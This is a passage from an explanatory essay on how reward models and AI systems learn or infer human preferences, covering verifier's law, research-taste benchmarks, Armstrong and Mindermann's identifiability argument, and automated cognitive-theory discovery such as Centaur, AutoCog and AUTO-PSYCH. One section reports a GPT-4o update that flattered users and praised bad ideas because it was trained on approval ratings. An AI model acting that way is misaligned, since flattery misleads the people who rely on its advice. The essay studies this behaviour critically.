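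The researchers also found that ordinary reward models failed to distinguish a narrow majority from unanimous agreement, possibly because developers often merge several votes into a single label. In the example with short and long answers, a majority vote of five raters would favour the short answer 65% of the time instead of 58%. This would raise the score difference from 0.32 to 0.61 without any change in the raters' preferences.

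### An update that flattered its users

Raters may reward the wrong thing even when they agree completely. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

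According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, and the company released the update.

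Suppose 80% of users give a thumbs-up when a chatbot praises their hopeless business plan, and 60% do so when it explains what is wrong. A reward model that predicts both figures perfectly will score the praise higher, and millions more ratings will only make its estimates more certain. The training did teach the model what people approve of. This is another case of shared error, and the trial with users couldn't reveal it because the trial also measured approval.

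OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the new reward contributed. Anthropic researchers had found more direct evidence in 2023, when they reported that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. If the question is factual, a developer can fix this by checking answers against the facts. But if someone asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her brother, there is no known correct answer to check against, and it is much harder to tell flattery from good advice.

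### Whether training needs answers it can check

In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this difference into a general rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are much harder to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

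The mechanism is convincing, because a model can learn a lot from a million attempts at a problem if each one is graded correctly. Wei also points out that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to check. This evidence is weaker because, as he notes, a benchmark without most of the properties that make checking easy would struggle to become popular, so there are few popular tests on which his rule could have failed.

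Recent progress mostly supports him. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Wu and colleagues found that models improved much faster on technical tests than at matching human judgements.

Developers have responded by making judgements easier to score. One method gives a judge model a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. For a question about chest pain, an answer might earn five points for advising an emergency call, three for asking about other symptoms and two for plain language. An answer that does everything except use plain language gets a reward of 0.8. Wei similarly recommends doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key, to make checking quick. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025),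 by Gunjal and colleagues, reports that this approach improved scores on a medical test, in the best case by more than a quarter, compared with using a judge model's overall rating as the reward. But that test also uses rubrics and a judge model, so the result shows that models can learn to meet written criteria, but is weaker evidence that patients would be better off.

Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) separate these two questions more clearly in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*. They asked AI agents to score well with a judge model without seeing its rubric. An agent submitted, for instance, a prompt for generating texts, saw how the judge scored the results, and tried again until it had used up a fixed number of scores. The agents did better when they had more scores to learn from, although one of the strongest, Claude Fable 5, stopped improving at the largest number allowed. They improved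 without any objective truth about what a good text is, so a model can evidently learn an opinion if someone holds it consistently and states it often enough.

This suggests splitting Wei's list in two. A rubric and a judge model can make scoring fast, cheap and finely graded for almost any task, but they can't make people agree on what is good or guarantee that a high score means high quality. Slow scoring gives a model little feedback to learn from, but even with fast scoring, training can raise the scores and produce a sycophantic chatbot if people disagree about what is good or the scores don't reflect quality.

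### Tasks that are hard to score

Several tests from 2026 examine "research taste", the ability to judge which scientific ideas are worth pursuing. Experts often disagree about this, and a definite answer may take years. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers compare research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident in their preferences, and estimated that a researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60% of the labels, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model did clearly worse than the researchers but is only just distinguishable from guessing.

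Models do much better when an experiment can answer the question. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended research problems, and a separate program ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar difference in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

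These results fit the verifier's law, but *TASTE* uses researchers' preferences as its answer key, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has the same problem because it compared models' proposals with what researchers published the following year. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far short on concrete approaches. This suggests that the models were poor at predicting which approaches scientists would take, but not necessarily that they were worse at science.

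METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long people need to complete it. In its original measurements, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that progress on tasks with checkable answers is still exponential. They also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, which is evidence against any strong version of the claim that training fails without checkable answers.

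It is less clear how much they are improving. In one of these tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged them. Newsroom America summarises the results as a rise from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year, but also reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. These descriptions are hard to reconcile unless a design could meet the bar without being useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

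Matt Putz, who worked on the study, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. This difficulty may explain part of the apparent gap between the two kinds of task. A program can count every extra coding problem a model solves, but when the score is a judge's opinion, disagreement among judges can hide a real improvement, just as the crowd's lead over the model disappeared in ChaosNLI when each item had only five labels.

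## From predicting behaviour to explaining it

A model can predict what people will do without showing why they do it. The shoppers who chose the right-most stockings could have been following either of two rules, and their choices couldn't show which. Explaining behaviour is even harder when the explanation involves what someone wants, because an odd choice may reflect an odd desire or a mistake.

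### Why behaviour alone does not reveal what someone wants

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into two parts. A reward function $R$ records how much she wants each outcome. A planner $p$ turns those wants into actions, and contains all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. Other people see only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$.

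Suppose a canteen offers two of three dishes each day. A woman always chooses soup over salad, soup over pie, and salad over pie. Here are three explanations of her choices, each with the values she would put on the dishes.

| Explanation | Soup | Salad | Pie | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wants soup and is rational** | 3 | 2 | 1 | takes the dish she values more |
| **Wants pie and always errs** | −3 | −2 | −1 | takes the dish she values less |
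| **Wants nothing in particular** | 0 | 0 | 0 | follows a fixed habit |

All three predict the same lunch choice for each menu. A model could therefore predict her choices perfectly without helping anyone decide what to cook for her birthday.

The trick behind the second row works for any person. For every planner $p$ there is an opposite planner, written $-p$, that treats each reward as if it had the opposite sign. Then

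$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

The two minus signs cancel in every situation, so adding dishes to the menu won't help. In fact, any set of desires is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the desires and produce the behaviour anyway, as in the third row.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last two, however far-fetched they may seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Running that program produces the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The third explanation is among the simplest possible because it consists of little more than a program for the behaviour and a zero for the reward. The second is the first with two minus signs added, so the two are almost equally simple.

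A realistic account of a person is probably longer than either. It has to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for something, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this step as a conjecture. The other results hold in programming languages where basic operations such as reversing a sign take little space. (Someone could invent a language in which the realistic account had a one-character name.)

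The argument assumes that we already know what the person would do in every situation. In ordinary research we don't, and simple explanations are useful because they often predict behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. Simplicity fails as a way to choose between explanations only when they predict the same behaviour in every situation.

### Assumptions, new situations and other evidence

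Assuming that people usually choose what they want is enough to rule out the woman who always errs, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that desires are unknowable. They call this assumption normative, because it sets a standard of rational behaviour that observation can't supply. We all make such assumptions about each other, and our judgements often agree.

The assumption still has to be correct. If we assume perfect rationality, we have to conclude that someone who keeps missing her train wants to miss it. Many methods allow for random mistakes, with people choosing better options more often but not always. But people also repeat the same mistakes, and a method that allows only for random mistakes will treat a repeated one as a preference.

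Watching someone in a new situation can let us tell apart explanations of their behaviour that aren't exact opposites. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or perhaps she wants to seduce him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens. If we watched her play when she knew Bob's cards, we could probably tell which explanation was right, provided she acted sensibly on that knowledge.

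Evidence from inside Alice's head would also help. If her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, she was after the money. We could check this in a computer program by reading the code, but in a brain we would first have to know which signals represent the cards, which itself requires interpretation.

We could also ask her what she wants. In the study of homes and films by Morris and colleagues, people's reports of what mattered to them matched their choices fairly well. A sceptic could reply that answering is also an act, so someone who always errs may misreport her desires too. We therefore have to assume something, but the assumption that people aren't perverse in everything they do is safer than most in psychology. Ordinary biases are a harder problem, because it is often unclear whether a choice was a mistake.

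### Is Centaur a theory of the mind?

Centaur predicts people's responses without a planner or reward that a psychologist could read. Its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They object that nobody had severely tested the model, so it is unclear whether it reproduces many of the effects that matter for psychological theory. They add that even a model that passed such tests might offer no theoretical insight, because a model can predict behaviour without explaining it.

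*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) compares Centaur with Soar and ACT-R, two long-running attempts to build a whole mind as a computer program. These programs specify mechanisms for memory, learning and decisions, and those mechanisms rule out some behaviour. No serious theory of this kind allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could learn either pattern if the data contained it. They praise the dataset and the collaboration behind it, but they think Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

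This objection applies more to Centaur's method of learning than to the finished model. Centaur learned from human transcripts, so it would presumably predict that people remember short lists better than long ones. But that prediction would not explain human memory, because the same network could have learned the opposite.

Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur and the participants didn't do quite the same experiments. Many participants saw pictures on a screen and had to respond in time, while Centaur received a written description. Nobody had given the written versions to people. Doing so would be easy and would show how much of the original behaviour remains when the experiments are put into text.

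In August 2026 the same group went further in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026). They imagine an infallible judge who decides whether two tasks are the same by comparing their instructions, goals and procedures. Playing a slot machine and memorising digits are different tasks for a person. Centaur, however, always reads a text and predicts what comes next, so the judge would rule that, for Centaur, the two tasks in each of the 12,720 possible pairs of its 160 experiments are the same. On this account, Centaur only reads a story about someone taking part in an experiment and never takes part itself.

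The comparison with a reader is apt, and it fits Centaur's trouble when it had to play games by itself. But whether two tasks count as the same depends on how we describe them. We could equally say that a person in a laboratory always does the same task, because she always receives light and sound and responds by moving her muscles. A better test of generality would be whether the network uses different internal computations for gambling and memory, which the thought experiment doesn't address.

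### The case for prediction

Even if Centaur isn't a theory, it can help people looking for one. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) argues that training an unrestricted model shows researchers roughly how much of a behaviour is predictable, and so how much a theory still misses. Fudenberg and colleagues got the same kind of benchmark from a table of average answers, but a network can provide it even when there are millions of problems and few people have answered each one.

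In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017), Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued more broadly that psychologists had focused so heavily on causes that much of the field consisted of intricate theories with little or no ability to predict behaviour. They wanted psychologists to borrow methods from machine learning, such as testing models on held-out data, and expected that more attention to prediction would eventually improve understanding too.

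Their criticism is fair, because a theory that explains one dataset and fails on the next may have explained only noise. But held-out data from the same experiment can't show what would happen if the experiment changed. A correct explanation should still predict when conditions change, so predictions under new conditions test a theory better than ordinary held-out data does.

### Scientific regret minimisation

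*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses a predictor to build an explanation. "Regret" here means mistakes a theory could have avoided.

1. Collect a large dataset and train an unrestricted model on it, such as a neural network.
2. Fit a simple, readable theory to the same data.
3. Find the cases where the theory and the network disagree most.
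4. Work out what those cases have in common, and add it to the theory.
5. Repeat until the theory predicts about as well as the network.
6. Test the additions in new experiments.

It may seem odd to compare the theory with a network instead of with what people did. Let $f(x)$ be the true share of people who would choose some option in case $x$, $g(x)$ the theory's prediction, and $y$ the recorded share, which includes noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

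$$E\big[(y-g(x))^2\big] = E\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

A researcher who picks the theory's largest errors from thousands of cases will therefore tend to pick the noisiest cases. A network learns from many similar cases, so with enough data its prediction can be closer to $f(x)$ than the recorded share is.

Agrawal and colleagues tried this on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it couldn't save everyone. They used 15 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory gave each kind of person or animal a value, with one penalty for pedestrians who were crossing illegally and another for those the car would have to swerve to save. The table shows the share of participants who let the people die in two of the dilemmas.

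| Dilemma | Recorded | Theory | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four people, or a dog and three cats** | 99% | 12% | 17% |
| **One person crossing illegally, or one animal crossing legally** | 30% | 70% | 27% |

The theory's prediction in the first row differed most from the data. But in 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of participants let the people die, so the theory was probably right and the recorded figure wrong. Chance can't explain a gap between 17% and 99% among 649 participants, so there may have been a fault in the data. The theory did fail in the second row, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that people always come before animals.

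After four rounds of such changes, the theory's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. The gain was small, but the method also revealed effects that nobody had been looking for. For example, the rule about people and animals didn't fully apply to criminals. In a new preregistered experiment, participants chose to save a criminal over a dog 11% to 28% less often than they chose to save other people over a dog.

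Another experiment tested whether participants forgave children for crossing illegally, but only if no adult was with them. Three of the four differences that Agrawal and colleagues had predicted were statistically significant. Seven of the eight comparisons in which they had predicted no difference also came out as expected.

These experiments confirm the patterns, but the reasons for them are less certain. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants don't grant criminals the protection they give other humans. Putting a low value on criminals' lives wouldn't explain the pattern, because the theory had already allowed for that. For children, the researchers propose that participants don't hold them fully responsible for breaking the law. Participants' choices fit that explanation, but nobody asked them whether it was their reason.

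### Centaur as a guide to a better theory

Training a network on one experiment takes far more data than most psychologists can collect. Centaur's developers instead used Centaur for an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. Each participant chose between two products after seeing whether four experts, with reliabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, approved of each product.

The developers first gave transcripts to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons step by step, and asked it to explain the choices. One suggestion was that people pick the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule explained the choices better than three established strategies, but not as well as Centaur. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure that combines errors with a penalty for complexity (lower is better).

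The developers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had predicted badly. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert liked it. The developers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies, one that counts all experts equally and one that relies mostly on the best. The new model scored 71.7, matching Centaur, and a person can read it.

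Suppose the average puts a weight of 0.9 on the strategy that favours the best expert. Combining the two strategies then gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21. If only the first and last experts approve of product A, it scores 1.21. If only the last three approve of product B, it scores 0.55 + 0.33 + 0.21 = 1.09. The model therefore tends to choose A, although more experts approve of B.

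The developers concluded that people combine simple strategies rather than add up weighted ratings. But the calculation shows that their model also adds up weighted ratings. The data count against the particular weights in the established strategy, which were the experts' stated reliabilities. Even a theory that is easy to read can have more than one interpretation. In this case, the data can't show whether someone blends two strategies or uses a single set of weights that favours the best expert, because both lead to the same choices.

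### Theories that computers find

Other researchers restrict the model from the start so that what it learns is readable. In 2021, Peterson and colleagues used their work on choices13k to develop a theory that keeps prospect theory's two curves, one for payoffs and one for probabilities, but has two versions of each. A neural network sets how much each version counts, depending on the gambles on offer. Under this theory, people weigh the same payoff differently in different contexts. The network is harder to interpret than the curves.

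In 2025, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar modelled how people and animals learn from rewards with networks of only one to four units. Such a network has so little memory that researchers can plot exactly how each reward changes it. The same year, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues had a language model write short programs that predict choices, then repeatedly rewrite the best ones. A psychologist can read the resulting programs line by line.

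*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applied program search to mistakes. In its puzzles, people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model edited a few lines of a program that solves the puzzle correctly. A computer ran each edited program and kept it only if it gave exactly the same wrong answer.

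The method reproduced 49% of the wrong answers analysed. One puzzle required people to find which of eight rotations and reflections fitted the surrounding cells, and some common mistakes matched programs that always used the same one. On puzzles with a human-written solution, the programs that reproduced mistakes were 19% shorter than the correct solutions. When the same procedure had to reproduce correct answers, it shortened the programs by only 5%. This suggests that people oversimplify. But the search covers only programs close to the correct one, so it would miss mistakes of a completely different kind. It also found a median of two different programs for each wrong answer, and we can't tell from the answer alone which one, if any, the person used.

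A new experiment can sometimes distinguish between two such programs. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoCog, a system that designs and runs these experiments. Language models defend two theories, each written as a program, and look for choices that the theories predict differently. AutoCog then recruits people online, compares their choices with both theories' predictions, and revises or replaces the weaker theory.

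AutoCog's first run with people also used products that experts either approved or didn't. After ten experiments with 250 participants, the best theory was that people exaggerate or flatten the differences between the experts' reliabilities. Jagadish and colleagues consider this theory analogous to the model that Centaur's developers had described as a blend of two strategies.

When experts gave numerical ratings instead, AutoCog proposed that ratings have diminishing returns, so going from 0 to 1 matters more than going from 4 to 5. In a preregistered follow-up, people chose the product with the advantage at the low end 58% of the time, clearly more than half. Raising all the ratings by the same amount should also have weakened people's preferences, but it did so by only three percentage points, with a margin of error that just includes zero.

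AutoCog had also found a rival theory that fitted equally well, in which people only notice whether a rating reaches some threshold. The researchers preferred diminishing returns because the threshold theory often predicted choice rates close to 50%. The follow-up compared diminishing returns with three older strategies but not with the threshold theory. With a threshold of 1, that theory also predicts that people will favour the product with the advantage at the low end.

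### AUTO-PSYCH and its alien minds

Another group's system, AUTO-PSYCH, searches in a similar way. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) describe its two loops in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*. In the inner loop, one AI agent looks for patterns in people's answers that the best current model fails to reproduce, and other agents write new models to try to reproduce them. In the outer loop, the system picks the questions that should best distinguish between the surviving models, asks people those questions online, and returns the answers to the inner loop.

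Nobody knows the true model of a human mind, so the researchers first tested AUTO-PSYCH on simulated participants whose model they knew. The participants judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. In some tests they followed a published theory that the system hadn't been given. In others they followed one of four "alien" models, unlike anything in the literature. One of these models rated a sequence as more random the more heads it had, for example, and another favoured long runs of the same result.

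Across all possible pairs of sequences, AUTO-PSYCH's models made predictions close to those of the planted models. The match was even closer for the aliens than for the published theories, perhaps because the aliens were simpler.

The system then ran nine experiments on coin flips with 359 people. Its best model predicted their choices much better than four published theories. The model has 17 parameters for the group and six more for each person, whereas none of the published theories have more than seven in total. When the researchers removed the model's parts one by one, the first few removals made little difference, but after that its predictions quickly got worse.

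A second task tested how people interpret ambiguous words. Someone who sees a blue square, a green square and a green circle, and hears "green", usually picks the green square, because the speaker would probably have said "circle" to mean the circle. AUTO-PSYCH produced three models for this task in separate runs. In a preregistered experiment with 1,108 new participants, two of them clearly beat the best earlier model and the third didn't. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that such models may predict well without giving psychologists a satisfying explanation.

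### What recovering a planted model proves

Language models are trained on the psychology literature, so they might propose familiar theories regardless of the data. AUTO-PSYCH's success with the aliens shows that it can use data to find a model that no psychologist would have suggested. If it had failed, there would be little reason to trust what it finds in people.

Success on planted models is weaker evidence about human minds, because each simulated participant followed a rule that a short program can express, and people may not. A system can also match a model's predictions without finding its mechanism. AUTO-PSYCH was tested only on predictions, but Jagadish and colleagues scored AutoCog on both predictions and mechanisms. With noise-free data, the better of AutoCog's two final theories typically predicted choice rates within about five percentage points of the planted strategy's. But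 when a language model judged how similar the theories' mechanisms were to the planted ones, they averaged only 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

AutoCog also had trouble with some odd strategies. It recovered one that alternates between the options and one that repeats the same choice, but within five rounds it failed to find one that relies on a single expert and another that goes against the majority. Jagadish and colleagues report that it could match the behaviour of these two as well when given 20 rounds.

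Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would remain however many rounds AUTO-PSYCH ran. The alien that finds sequences with more heads more random picks the one that looks more random to it. A second alien could find sequences with more tails more random, misunderstand the question, and always pick the one that looks less random. Both would choose the sequence with more heads every time. AUTO-PSYCH could predict either perfectly, but it could not distinguish them without assuming that participants understand the question or finding some way to check.
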